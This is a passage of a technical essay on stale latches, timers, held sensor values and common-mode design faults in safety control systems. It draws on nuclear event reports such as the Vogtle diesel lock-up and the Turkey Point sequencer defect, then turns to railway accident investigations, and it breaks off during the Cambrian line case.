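# Stale control states, silent failures and common-mode faults in automated control systems

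## What control systems remember, and how that memory goes out of date

A control system measures a process, such as the pressure in a vessel or the voltage on a power line, and moves valves, switches or motors to keep the process where its operators want it. A protection system monitors for a dangerous condition and, when one appears, shuts the process down or starts emergency equipment. Both act on present measurements and on stored information, for instance that a trip signal arrived a minute ago or that a timer has forty seconds left.

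A *stale state* is a stored value or signal that a controller still acts on after the condition it represented has changed. It may keep a pump running after it is no longer needed, which is usually a nuisance, or block a command that is badly needed. Nuclear plants are useful for studying stale states because regulators publish the logic of their protection systems in unusual detail.

### A relay that holds itself on

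A relay is an electromagnet that opens and closes electrical contacts. Suppose a relay controls a motor with two push-buttons, start and stop. Pressing start sends current through the relay's coil, which closes two contacts. One supplies the motor. The other is wired in parallel with the start button, so current still reaches the coil and the motor keeps running after the operator lets go. The stop button is wired in series with the coil. Pressing it cuts the current, and both contacts open. Releasing it doesn't restart the motor, because the contact in parallel with the start button is now open.

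Written as logic, with *S* for start, *R* for stop and *L* for the state of the relay:

$$L_{k+1} = (S_k \lor L_k) \land \lnot R_k$$

The *L* on the right-hand side is the memory. Engineers call this arrangement a *latch* or *seal-in*, a circuit or program element that keeps a signal on after its trigger has gone. A *reset* is the action or condition that clears the latch. The expression doesn't include the reason somebody pressed start, so the relay stays on even if that reason disappears.

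Some latched relays reset automatically, while others must be reset by hand. *Emergency Diesel Generator Control and Monitoring* (2011), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes typical circuits for the engine-driven generator that powers a plant's safety equipment when the grid fails. The relay that stops the engine latches itself because the engine takes a few minutes to roll to a halt. A timer breaks the latch after 120 seconds, based on a designer's guess about how long the signal will be needed. The relay that shuts the engine down on a fault also latches through its own contact, but it stays latched until a person clears the fault and resets it by hand, which depends on somebody knowing that the latch is there.

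### Why designers latch protection on purpose

IEEE Standard 603, a set of criteria from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, governs safety systems in American nuclear plants. Its clause 5.2 requires that a protective action, once begun, run to completion, and that returning the system to normal take deliberate operator action. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) directs reviewers to check the logic diagrams for seal-in features that let protective actions finish. The completion rule is older than IEEE 603 and also covers protective actions that an operator starts. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* required those actions to run to completion under the earlier IEEE 279-1971.

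The NRC explains in its systems manual for Westinghouse reactors that the latch stops operators from interrupting a valid actuation, because some equipment needs several seconds to line up and an interruption could leave valves and pumps in the wrong arrangement. Without a latch, the protection could also switch itself off halfway through an accident, since pumping water into a leaking system can raise the pressure back above the trigger setpoint while the leak is still there.

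Designers don't latch everything, though. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a reactor design submitted for American licensing. Manual reset is the default in that design, and each exception needs a justification, but some signals clear automatically once the protection system determines that the initiating condition has gone.

### One safety injection signal from trigger to reset

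A pressurised-water reactor circulates water through its core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A vessel called the pressuriser maintains that pressure. If a pipe breaks, the plant loses coolant, and safety injection then pumps in water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons.

In the Westinghouse logic that the NRC describes, safety injection starts when two of three channels show pressurizer pressure below 1,807 pounds per square inch (about 125 bar). High pressure in the containment building, two patterns of steam-line readings and a manual button can also start it. The logic may already hold a stored state by then, because operators can block the low-pressure trigger during a planned shutdown once pressure has dropped below 1,915 pounds per square inch. The logic removes the block automatically when pressure rises again, so the block can't easily outlast the shutdown.

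**Latch.** The trigger energises a relay that serves as retentive memory. Through further relays, it trips the reactor, starts the injection pumps, closes valves on non-essential pipes through the containment wall, switches the steam generators to auxiliary feedwater and starts the diesels. All this equipment keeps receiving the signal even if the pressure recovers. The designers accepted that a brief dip in pressure can therefore leave a plant injecting water it doesn't need.

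**Load sequencing.** The diesels start on every safety injection signal, even if the grid is healthy, and run unloaded unless off-site power fails. If it fails, they can't start all the pumps at once. A large motor typically draws five to eight times its normal full-load current while starting, according to the NRC training text, and the engine takes roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to extra fuel. Meanwhile, the generator slows and its voltage drops. A *load sequencer* therefore connects the equipment in timed steps. At the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, according to the *V.C. Summer Power Station Safety Analysis Report* (2023), the sequencer starts cooling-water pumps, feedwater pumps and building coolers at set intervals, and disconnects and locks out equipment that has no safety role.

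A sequencer has to keep track of how far it has got, and that record can go stale. Suppose the grid fails some seconds after safety injection began, while the signal is still latched. The two events are not independent, since tripping a large reactor removes generation from the grid and can itself bring the voltage down. The NRC's *Issue 171*, a safety review that grew partly out of a design deficiency at the Surry plant in Virginia, identified several ways this sequence could go wrong:

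- The diesels could try to pick up the whole previously connected load at once.
- Circuit breakers could lock themselves out after opening and closing repeatedly.
- The sequencer's timers could lock up, with the loss of all automatic loading for the accident.

A *lock-up* occurs when stored control states block a new valid command until they are reset. Event reports from the Vogtle plant in Georgia describe one.

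The NRC ranked the issue as high priority in June 1995, based on a calculation that assumed every operating plant was in the worst-case condition, although the agency thought that probably no more than 10% to 20% were. Later studies estimated that the issue contributed far less to the risk of core damage, and the NRC closed it without new requirements.

**Reset.** In the Westinghouse circuit, operators can't cancel the signal until a timer, usually set to 60 seconds, has run out and the reactor trip breakers are open, which confirms that the reactor has tripped. Pressing the reset button then energises a second relay, which seals itself in around the button, as in the motor circuit, and drops out the first relay. This removes the start command but doesn't stop any pumps or move any valves, so operators then stop or realign equipment piece by piece. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the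 licensing description of a later Westinghouse design, explains that equipment behaves the same way there because each component latches individually on the signal, and clearing the signal leaves those latches in place.

The reset relay is now a stored state too, and probably the most worrying one. While it stays energised, it blocks every automatic safety injection signal. If the pressure fell again an hour later, injection would not start until an operator pressed the manual button. The block ends when somebody starts injection by hand or closes the reactor trip breakers. If a trigger is still present when the breakers close, the whole actuation begins again, so the NRC manual advises operators to check that all the signals are clear before closing them.

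### Four kinds of stored state

Latches are the simplest kind of memory. A latch has the same effect whether it has been on for a second or a month.

Timers store a count, and often hold an output once the count is complete. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a timed signal that starts opening the valves that depressurise the reactor when all alternating-current power has been lost for nearly 24 hours, which is as long as the batteries are designed to last. The signal stays on when power returns, and operators reset it by hand after the batteries have recharged. It isn't stale in the meantime, even though power is back, because it relates to the batteries, which are still low. Whether a stored state is out of date depends on which condition the designer meant it to represent, and operators can't always tell that from the control room.

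A *last good value* is a reading that a controller keeps using after the sensor behind it has failed a validity check. Many digital controllers hold this value to keep running through a dropout of a second or two. During a longer dropout, the controller regulates the process using an outdated reading. Unless the display marks the held value, it looks like an ordinary, very steady measurement.

The last kind is an estimate or memory built from past data. The AP1000 design uses a modest example, a steam-line pressure signal with lead-lag compensation, which makes the signal respond to how fast the pressure is changing as well as to its present level. A textbook form of the calculation, with measurement *x*, output *y*, time step Δ and two time constants τ₁ and τ₂, is:

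$$y_k = \frac{\tau_2\, y_{k-1} + (\tau_1 + \Delta)\, x_k - \tau_1\, x_{k-1}}{\tau_2 + \Delta}$$

The controller has to store the previous output and the previous measurement, but this memory fades, unlike a latch's. Each step multiplies the old output by τ₂/(τ₂ + Δ), so an engineer can calculate from the design how quickly its influence fades. With τ₂ at 5 seconds and Δ at 0.1 seconds, less than 1% remains after 25 seconds.

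A *learned controller* maps measurements to actions using a function fitted by training, usually a neural network, rather than one written by an engineer. Some learned controllers use only the current measurements, while recurrent ones also carry a *hidden state*, a set of numbers passed from one time step to the next. The hidden state belongs to this last kind of memory.

### Telling a stale state from other faults

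Unlike a wrong measurement, a stale state was usually true when the controller stored it. The two also need different repairs. Replacing a faulty pressure transmitter corrects the measurement, but it doesn't clear a latch that the transmitter set while it was faulty. Both problems can occur together, as when a transmitter fails and the controller holds its last good value.

A *silent failure*, unlike an announced one, produces no alarm or other sign that operators or monitors would notice when it occurs. The diesel circuits in the NRC training text include relays whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when a section of the control circuit loses power. Without them, a dead starting circuit would look just like a healthy one waiting for a command. Silent failures matter most in equipment that rarely has to act. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts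 protection in the low-demand category if it has to act no more than once a year. A silent fault in such a system could persist for months until a test or an emergency exposes it.

Stale states can also set off alarms. In the same diesel circuits, a relay latches a start failure and sounds an alarm if the engine hasn't reached a low threshold speed within seven seconds. A slow engine may miss that limit and still reach full speed. The alarm then indicates a failed start while the diesel is running, and it stays latched until an operator resets it. The NRC text advises that operators can ignore that alarm. The failure relay also ends the start attempt when it operates, so a relay left latched might well obstruct the next start, depending on the circuit.

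A *spurious actuation* is a protective action that starts when no plant condition calls for it. To prevent the depressurisation valves from opening spuriously, the AP1000 has a separate device in each division of its protection system that keeps them closed until a water tank used for emergency injection begins to drain. Operators must use two controls at once to open the valves by hand. Such measures make spurious actuation less likely, but they don't end an action that started for a valid reason and continued after it was no longer needed.

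### Redundancy, and what it leaves uncovered

Safety systems guard against broken parts by *redundancy*, which means having more equipment than the function needs. At V.C. Summer, three or four measurement channels for each variable feed two separate sets of logic. A *train* is a redundant set of equipment that can perform the safety function alone. In the Westinghouse layout, train A starts the A diesel and pumps, train B starts the B diesel and pumps, and either train is enough to deal with an accident.

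Such a design must meet the *single-failure criterion*, which requires that no single failure within the safety system prevent the protective action when it is needed. A *single failure* here means the failure of one component and its direct consequences. Under the NRC's strict application of the criterion, analysts first assume every failure that the accident itself would cause, and that equipment without safety qualification behaves in whichever way makes things worse. They then add one random failure anywhere in the safety system, and the system must still do its job.

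Two redundant trains protect a system much less if one cause can disable both. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more redundant items from one shared cause, and engineers call it *common-mode* when the items also fail in the same way. The NRC is particularly concerned about digital systems because redundant channels may share data and processing equipment through which a fault can spread, and because a programming error can defeat hardware redundancy if every copy of the software contains it.

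Stale states do not fit well into this scheme. A latch that holds as designed has not failed, so an analysis that assumes one component failure at a time may never examine it. The trains are also not independent in this respect. If both contain the same logic, and the same accident and subsequent loss of grid power affect both, their latches and timers can end up in the same unhelpful state even though every relay is working.

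## Nuclear event reports of signals that outlasted their purpose

American nuclear plants must report many kinds of equipment problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes the reports. Several describe a stored signal, mode or timer that blocked the next action the plant needed. Some of these cases began with a broken part, but in others every part worked and the problem came from how the designers had connected the circuits.

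### Three kinds of report

An *event notification* is a short report that a plant makes to the NRC by phone or email, sometimes with a deadline of hours. At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, an electrical disturbance in October 2025 isolated the control room's ventilation, and a blown fuse then kept one cooling unit from starting. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025), the plant's staff called about seven and a half hours later, within an eight-hour limit. A notification records the time and the affected equipment, often before engineers have found the cause.

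A *licensee event report* is an account of an event at a nuclear plant, written by the company that holds the plant's operating licence. In 1982 it was a one-page coded form with a few lines of text. By 1995 it could run to 23 pages, with a cause, a safety analysis and a list of corrections, and licensees issued supplements as they learned more. It is usually the best source on causes, although the company that writes it also has to answer for the event.

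An *information notice* is a warning from NRC staff to other plants that might have the same problem. Plants don't have to act on it or reply. The staff pick incidents for their lessons, so a notice can show how a failure happens but not how common it is.

### A failed card that held a breaker closed

Electric power holds a reactor's control rods out of the core. The power passes through two reactor trip breakers in series, one for each train, and opening either breaker drops the rods.

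In Westinghouse's solid-state protection system, a circuit board called a driver card keeps 48 volts on two devices at each breaker for as long as the reactor can safely run. One device is a coil that opens the breaker when it loses voltage. The other is a relay that starts a separate opening mechanism, the shunt trip, when it loses the same voltage. Each breaker has two different ways to open, which should protect it against a defect in either.

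Both ways depend on the same pair of transistors on the card. The card keeps 48 volts on both devices while there is no reason to trip, and a trip signal removes the voltage by turning the transistors off. If a short circuit damages one transistor so that it conducts permanently, the voltage stays on whatever the protection logic does, and neither device opens the breaker.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-18* (1985) lists three such failures within four and a half years at unit 2 of the North Anna plant in Virginia. Staff found and repaired all three before the reactor ran at power with them. One followed the installation of the shunt trip relay, which was meant to add diversity. At Sequoyah unit 2 in Tennessee, the fault lasted until the card was needed. On 12 January 1985, with the reactor at about 96% power, a valid trip signal arrived but the train A breaker stayed closed. The train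 B breaker opened and the rods went in. The operator noticed at once and also tripped the reactor by hand.

Sequoyah's staff first attributed this to a random failure. They later found that someone had probably measured the voltage across the coil with a multimeter set to read current. A meter on that setting has very little resistance, so it shorted the card's output.

The plants tested each card every 60 days and nothing monitored it between tests, so a failed card could go unnoticed for up to two months. The NRC pointed out that if the need for the Sequoyah trip had arisen while staff were testing train B, no automatic trip would have occurred.

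The same fault recurred six years later. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-18, Supplement 1* (1991) describes a trip from full power at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina on 3 June 1991. The operators confirmed that the rods were in and that power was falling. About 22 seconds after the trip signal, they discovered that the train A breaker was still closed and opened it with the control room switch.

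The card had passed its test on 16 May. Two days later, electricians replaced the breaker's closing coil and the trip switch. They used temporary wires in a cramped cubicle and probably shorted the card. The only check after that work was cycling the breakers twice from the control room, which didn't test the card. The reactor's automatic trip therefore depended on train B alone for about sixteen days.

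In 1985, Westinghouse had offered a modified card with a fusible link in its output as a remedy. A short circuit melts the link, which cuts the voltage to both devices and opens the breaker, so the failure is immediately apparent. Shearon Harris's owner had decided that testing after maintenance was enough and kept the old card, but its procedure then omitted the test Westinghouse had recommended.

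In each of these cases, the other train was available or worked. The plants lost the diversity within one train because its two opening mechanisms shared an upstream part. The NRC's *Issue 115*, a review of the Westinghouse system's reliability, considered the driver card failures as a possible common-mode weakness. The NRC closed the review in 1989 without new requirements.

### How the Vogtle diesel locked itself out

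On 20 March 1990, unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was about four weeks into a refuelling shutdown. Staff had lowered the reactor's cooling water to the middle of the main pipes for maintenance, and a pump was circulating it to remove heat from the used fuel. One transformer supplied both safety buses, the switchboards that feed the two trains of safety equipment. The other transformer was out of service and the train B diesel generator was disassembled, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25*.

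At 8:20 a.m., a fuel truck backed into a support under a power line, and the transformer disconnected. The train A diesel started, began powering its bus and ran for 80 seconds before its protection stopped it.

The diesel did not run again for 19 minutes, according to Georgia Power's *Loss of Offsite Power Leads to Site Area Emergency* (1990), apparently a draft of the plant owner's event report. The engine then stopped again after 70 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, operators started it with an emergency button beside it, and it kept running. By then the reactor had been without its cooling pump for 36 minutes, and the water had warmed from 90°F to 136°F (32°C to 58°C). At that rate, the water would have begun to boil about an hour later.

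The delay came from the interaction between the diesel's start circuit and the load sequencer, which the NRC's *Diesel Generator Failure Review and Analysis* traces in detail:

1. A protective trip cuts off the engine's fuel and keeps it off for two minutes, to make sure that the engine stops completely.
2. The bus loses voltage at once. The sequencer latches this undervoltage signal and sends the diesel a start signal.
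3. The start signal can open the starting-air valves for at most five seconds, and only while the engine is turning at less than 200 revolutions per minute. A tripped engine takes about 25 seconds to slow down that far, so the five seconds run out with the valves still shut.
4. The five-second timer then seals in and disables every normal start, including the button in the control room, until the start signal goes away.
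5. The sequencer removes the start signal only after it has finished connecting loads, which requires a running diesel.

The sequencer's latch has the same form as the motor relay's. With *L* for the latched start signal, *U* for undervoltage and *C* for a completed loading cycle:

$$L_{k+1} = (U_k \lor L_k) \land \lnot C_k$$

The air valves open only if three conditions hold together, where *t* is the time since the latch came on and *n* is the engine speed in revolutions per minute:

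$$A_k = L_k \land (t_k < 5\ \text{s}) \land (n_k < 200)$$

After a trip, *n* falls below 200 at about *t* = 25 seconds, so *A* never becomes true. The engine doesn't start, *C* never becomes true either, and *L* stays on. Two minutes after the trip, the fuel was available again, the engine was at rest and the bus still needed power. The start signal was present the whole time but had no effect, because the circuit responds to a start signal only when it first appears.

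### What the Vogtle operators could see

The panel beside the engine showed many alarms after the first trip. An operator looked them over and reset them without writing them down, because the priority was to restore power. Neither of the plant's computers recorded the diesel's trip alarms, so nobody has established for certain why the engine stopped the first time. In any case, the alarms showed the engine's condition, and the start logic was now blocking a restart. The NRC's investigators found confusion over whether something had broken or some other condition was keeping the diesel from running. Slides on the event in the NRC's files list the operators' incomplete understanding of the start logic and sequencer among the contributing causes.

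The shift supervisor pressed the sequencer's reset button, but it had no effect. The button was designed to give operators back control of individual pumps once the bus had power again, not to remove the start signal from a dead bus. The supervisor then switched the sequencer's power supply off and on. This erased the latch, which removed the start signal and let the five-second timer reset. When the sequencer powered up, it detected the undervoltage again and sent a new start signal, and the engine started.

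After the second trip the circuits locked up in the same way. An operator later told the NRC that he and his colleagues went back down to the sequencer because a valid start signal was still present. The same power cycle would probably have worked again. The emergency start, which had been available since the first trip, succeeded because the locked timer doesn't block it. It also bypasses most of the engine's protective trips.

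The trips were probably false alarms. Three switches monitor the temperature of the water that cools the engine, and any two can stop it. They should have been set to 200°F, but an independent laboratory found them set between 162°F and 195°F, while the water at that point was at roughly 156°F to 163°F. When Georgia Power vented the air from two of the switches to make them signal a high temperature, it reproduced both the alarms and the 70-second run. It concluded that the calibration method was unsuitable and changed it, then had to change it again after another failure. If that diagnosis is right, one bad method left several switches set too low, and the two-out-of-three vote gave no protection against that.

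The investigators concluded that no equipment failure was involved in the lock-up, and they didn't consider it a bad feature. It stops operators from repeatedly restarting an engine that may be damaging itself, and it saves the compressed air that starts the engine. These reasons are good when the engine has a real fault, but weaker when the trip was false and the bus has no other source of power. The NRC's *Lock-Up of Emergency Diesel Generator and Load Sequencer Control Circuits* (1991) emphasized that the operators had no training on the lock-up and no procedure for clearing it, and that with either they could have restarted the diesel promptly.

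Georgia Power changed the logic on both units so that a loss of grid power now triggers an emergency start, which most trips can't interrupt. If one of the remaining trips stops the engine, the circuit still locks out until someone presses a clearly labelled reset button at the engine's panel.

Maintenance had already removed Vogtle's redundancy. The lock-up then removed the last source of power for the cooling pump. The same lock-up would have followed any trip that left the bus without voltage.

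### Resets that fail, and resets that block

On 14 November 1990, staff at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin were testing a diesel after replacing its governor, the device that controls engine speed. They had set the governor incorrectly, and the engine tripped on overspeed before the sequencer had finished its cycle. This left the sequencer in a state that would have prevented it from loading the diesel after the next valid start.

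The sequencer had no convenient reset switch, so technicians had to disconnect wires inside the cabinet. On the first attempt they disconnected them only for a moment, but the sequencer's time-delay relays needed about 90 seconds without power to run down. The remote indications then led the operators to believe, wrongly, that the sequencer had reset. Finding the problem and completing a successful test took about two hours. The problem affected only one diesel, which was not needed at the time, but in an emergency the same indications would have given an operator good reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

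A diesel trip in the middle of the loading cycle can also set up a more severe failure, and Vogtle's sequencer had this vulnerability. The equipment already connected by the sequencer stays connected, so if operators restart the diesel by hand without resetting the sequencer, the engine picks up all those loads in one step and may trip again.

As with the Westinghouse reset relay, clearing a signal can leave a blocking state behind. The NRC's *Issue 26* concerns a test at San Onofre unit 1 in California, reported in September 1980. Under the plant's accident procedure, operators were to block the safety injection signal after injection had started. If grid power then failed, the sequencer would not automatically reload the injection pumps onto the diesel generators. NRC staff had examined the same problem in 1976 and considered it resolved at all operating plants, so its reappearance cast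 doubt on how they had checked. *Issue 171* later covered the wider problem of losing grid power after an accident has begun.

### A shutdown mode that lasted thirty seconds too long

When operators shut down a diesel generator at Rancho Seco in California, the engine slowed from 900 to 600 revolutions per minute and idled for 15 minutes in a "maintenance shutdown" mode. During this time, the control logic kept the output breaker open. If the grid failed while the engine was idling, the engine was supposed to speed up and the generator was supposed to supply power to the bus.

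On 1 June 1985, with the reactor shut down for refuelling, staff switched off a bus for planned work while its diesel was idling. The engine sped up and the breaker closed, as intended. But the diesel's shutdown mode stayed on for 30 seconds after the undervoltage signal arrived, so its logic detected a closed breaker and opened it. The bus lost voltage again, a new undervoltage signal closed the breaker, and the shutdown mode reopened it. The breaker kept cycling, which made the diesel unusable. Presumably each new signal restarted the 30 seconds, which would explain why the cycling didn't stop by itself.

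The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-73* (1985) traces the error to the interface between the engine maker's shutdown logic and the circuits added by the plant's designer, Bechtel. The error had been there from the start, but routine tests never ran in shutdown mode, and no undervoltage signal had arrived in that mode before. The owner fixed it with a relay that cancels shutdown mode as soon as the signal appears.

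Unlike the Vogtle lock-up, this failure was easy to see, because a large breaker kept opening and closing. The notice doesn't record how operators stopped it. The failure affected the one diesel in shutdown mode, but the same error could have disabled any diesel idling when the grid failed.

### A test block that the real signal kept in place

Turkey Point, in Florida, has two reactors, units 3 and 4, and four load sequencers, one for each train of each unit. From late 1991, the sequencers were programmable controllers that tested themselves continuously. During a test, the program simulated an accident signal and applied an *inhibit*, a second signal that kept the simulated one from starting real pumps. If a real accident signal arrived, the program was supposed to stop the test, remove the inhibit and start the equipment.

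On 3 November 1994, during a test of unit 4's safety systems, a safety injection signal from unit 4 reached unit 3's sequencer 3A. The sequencer should have started its injection pump after three seconds, but the pump didn't start.

Florida Power & Light, the owner, explained why in a licensee event report, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995). In five of the test steps, the inhibit belonged to a latch that the test signal switched on. A real safety injection signal could then hold the latch on after the test signal had gone. In simplified form, with *I* for the inhibit, *T* for the test signal and *S* for a real safety injection signal:

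$$I_{k+1} = T_k \lor (I_k \land S_k)$$

When no real signal arrives, *S* is false and the inhibit ends with the test. If *S* becomes true while *T* is still on, the program cancels the test and *T* goes off, but the inhibit remains because *I* and *S* are both true. On this logic, the demand for safety injection keeps safety injection blocked until the accident signal goes away.

A full self-test cycle took about sixteen hours, roughly an hour for each step. The five faulty steps left each sequencer unable to respond properly for about five hours of every cycle. Four of the steps blocked signals from the sequencer's own train, and one blocked signals from the other unit. All four sequencers had the same defect in their logic, so both trains of a reactor could fail together while both sequencers were in an affected step. If their test cycles had started at the same moment, this would have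 been possible for a quarter of the time. The defect had an effect only while grid power was available.

The sequencer had left its self-test without an alarm, which is the correct response to a real signal, and a small light on its input card confirmed that the signal was present. The idle pump was the only sign that something was wrong.

The operators could still have started the pumps by hand, so the seriousness of the defect depended on how quickly they did so. Six control-room crews later ran simulated accidents with failed sequencers. For a large pipe break with the grid available, they took between 1 minute 30 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds to get all the available safety equipment running. Westinghouse calculated that a delay of 3 minutes 15 seconds would let the hottest fuel cladding reach 1,922°F (1,050°C), and the owner estimated that it would stay below the 2,200°F (1,204°C)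 limit for delays of up to four minutes. That gave the slowest crew a margin of only 45 seconds. The simulations took place just two days after the plant found the fault, and in ordinary training sessions that summer, crews had needed four to five minutes to finish lining up equipment after a complete sequencer failure. Injection would begin before the line-up was complete, so these longer times don't contradict the owner's view that the core would have survived.

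Both the designer of the detailed logic and the independent reviewer had missed the interaction. Nobody had tested real signals during every step of the self-test. The NRC's inspectors called the 1991 design work an apparent violation and found that the owner had responded too narrowly to an earlier information notice about a sequencer self-test problem at another plant.

### A breaker that ignores a command it has already received

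The search for further errors at Turkey Point found another stored state. Large circuit breakers usually have *anti-pumping* logic, which prevents them from repeatedly opening and closing. If a breaker receives open and close commands together, it stays open until both commands have gone and a new close command arrives.

When the grid failed, each sequencer disconnected the equipment from its bus and began reconnecting it about 16 seconds later. If a safety injection signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after the power loss, the program sent an unnecessary second disconnect command, which overlapped with the command to close the breakers feeding the plant's 480-volt equipment. The anti-pumping logic blocked the close command. By the time the disconnect command ended, the sequencer had passed that step, and it never sent the close command again.

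The lost equipment would have included valves needed for safety injection and the cooling fans for unit 4's diesels, which would have overheated after about 14 minutes without them. With both units off the grid and injection signals in both trains, all four sequencers could have failed in this way. The failure is improbable because only a pipe break of one particular size would trigger injection within the half-second window. No accident or routine test had exposed this flaw. The owner's engineers found it in June 1995 while checking the software changes meant to fix the self-test defect, and a test on the plant's training sequencer confirmed it.

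### A timer that wouldn't reset

One of the least documented cases dates from August 1982, when staff at the Cook plant in Michigan were testing the relays that time the loading of the diesel generators. The timer for one residual heat removal pump, which cools the reactor after shutdown, would not reset properly. They opened the timer, found its switch and plunger misaligned, realigned them and put it back.

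The NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) for docket 50-315, Cook's first reactor, contains little more than this. It doesn't explain what the pump would have done in an emergency. A timer that hasn't returned to zero might start its pump too early or not at all, depending on how it is stuck. Nothing suggests operators had any sign of the fault before the test. The event matters mainly as the plainest example of a worn or misassembled part that keeps an old state.

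### Recent notifications

The public record of a failure may contain little detail, as with a more recent one at unit 2 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. On 30 May 2026, a load sequencer failed there, and train B's emergency equipment started, including its injection pumps, containment spray pump and auxiliary feedwater pump. No valves moved and the plant remained stable.

The NRC's rules class a spurious actuation like this one as *invalid*, which lets the owner phone the NRC within 60 days instead of writing a licensee event report. Palo Verde's owner phoned on day 54. The resulting paragraph in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2026* (2026) attributes the event to the sequencer but doesn't identify the failed part or record whether the start signal stayed on and how the operators cleared it. An actuation signal that stays on because of one failed part would normally count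 as invalid too, so the events most relevant to this section may be the least documented.

The same page has an entry from the Hatch plant in Georgia, where one of two radiation trip units was out for repair. When technicians switched off the power supply to the other on 25 May 2026, valves in the containment system partly isolated, because the logic treats a unit without power as tripped. In effect, the logic had counted the missing unit as tripped since its removal. Neither entry, nor the one from Wolf Creek, establishes that a single failed part left a signal on after its purpose had ended.

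### Broken parts and working designs

| Case | What was wrong | State that persisted | What cleared it | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna, Sequoyah, Shearon Harris | Shorted transistor | Voltage on both trip devices | Repairing or replacing the card | One train affected, other train available |
| Cook, 1982 | Misaligned timer switch | Old timer position | Realigning the switch | One pump's timer affected |
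| Vogtle, 1990 | Nothing in the start circuits | Start signal and expired timer | Cycling the sequencer's power | Other train already out for maintenance |
| Kewaunee, 1990 | Nothing in the sequencer | Unfinished loading cycle | About 90 seconds without power | One diesel, under test |
| Rancho Seco, 1985 | Error in the logic design | Shutdown mode | Not recorded | One diesel affected |
| Turkey Point, self-test | Error in the software logic | Test inhibit | End of the accident signal | Same defect in all four sequencers |
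| Turkey Point, breakers | Error in the software timing | Rejected close command | A fresh close command | All four sequencers exposed |

Each broken part affected one train. A plant can repair a broken part, and a test that exercises the part will reveal the fault, although the Shearon Harris electricians showed how easily a test can miss it. Design errors are harder to contain because a plant normally builds the same logic into every train. At Turkey Point, replacing a sequencer with an identical spare would have left the error in place.

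Both systems worked as designed, though in different senses. The Turkey Point program followed its logic diagrams, but the diagrams contradicted the stated intention that a real signal should always override a test. A reviewer comparing the diagrams with that intention could in principle have caught the mistake. Vogtle's circuits also matched their diagrams, and the investigators could justify each delay and interlock individually. Because no single element was wrong, a review would have had to trace the particular sequence of a start, a trip and a continuing loss of power to find the problem.

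Sometimes the damage was outside the controller that held the state. At Vogtle, a latch in the sequencer held a timer in the diesel's start circuit. At Rancho Seco, the equipment came from different designers. In both cases, each piece of equipment would have passed if tested separately.

### What the reports cannot give

These reports can't give a failure rate, which requires both the number of failures and the number of opportunities for failure. The reports cover only some of the failures, and nobody records how often a diesel trips with its bus dead or how often a signal arrives during a vulnerable half-second. Even the count of failures is unreliable, because one event can appear in many documents. Vogtle appears in two information notices, an investigation report, an owner's report and the papers of a licensing hearing. The reported cause of an event can also change. The Sequoyah failure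 was first described as random and later attributed to a maintenance error, a difference that matters a great deal when estimating whether two trains could fail together.

The larger gap in the event reports is the cases that nobody noticed. The Turkey Point defect existed for about three years and was found only because a test happened to coincide with one step of the self-test on sequencer 3A. The defect blocked a signal from the other unit during only one hour in sixteen, so at almost any other time the pump would have started and the staff would have recorded a successful test.

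Stored states are also unusually hard to trace, because clearing them removes the evidence. Switching the power off and on cleared the Vogtle latch and left no damaged part to examine, and the diesel ran normally in later tests. That event was serious enough to bring a federal investigation team to the site, but a similar lock-up that a technician clears by cycling the power during routine work may never be reported.

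## Accident investigations from railways, aircraft and power grids

After a serious failure on a railway, an aircraft or a power grid, an outside body often investigates instead of the operating company, sometimes by reproducing the failure in a laboratory. Six such investigations and one aviation safety directive are relevant to stale states. Most of these seven involved a stored description of the world, such as whether a train occupied a stretch of track, while the nuclear cases mostly involved stored commands.

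### An occupied track that the computer held as empty

Railways detect trains with *track circuits*. A small current runs along the rails of a section to a relay at the far end. When a train enters, its axles connect the two rails and keep the current from reaching the relay, which drops out to show that the section is occupied. A broken wire or a dead power supply also makes the relay drop out, so common faults like these turn a signal red and stop trains unnecessarily.

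On the high-speed line near Wenzhou, in eastern China, a computerised controller of the type LKD2-T1 read the track circuits and set the signals. On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning damaged the equipment. Railway Gazette traces the error to a failed fuse in the LKD2-T1 assembly, which appears to have cut off track detection. The controller went on using the readings it had collected before the failure, when the section was empty. With *m* for the reading and *m̂* for the value that the controller used:

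$$\hat m_k = \begin{cases} m_k & \text{if a new reading arrives} \\ \hat m_{k-1} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

The computer kept the last good value with no limit on its age. In the second case, a relay that lost power would have shown "occupied", but the computer lacked that protection because it kept the old value.

The lightning also disturbed the track circuits' signals to passing trains, and the automatic protection on one train stopped it in the section. The controller still recorded the section as empty and showed a green signal to the train behind. The first train had just started moving again when the second ran into it. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Han (2012).

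Staff knew something was wrong with the signalling. A station technician had noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which was wrongly showing green. When the track appears empty, a false green looks exactly like a working signal. The dispatcher could have asked where the first train was, but the equipment gave him no particular reason to. The warning to the second driver came too late.

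### Speed restrictions that never reached the trains

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. A computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre, sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, and a screen in the cab displays both. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a server passes them to the radio block centre. The centre stores them and sends the server a report of what it holds, which the server displays to the signallers.

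*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how this arrangement failed. Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, a train requested part of a permission that it had already released and the system had since given to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it was programmed to do after such conflicts. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, and staff had a routine for them.

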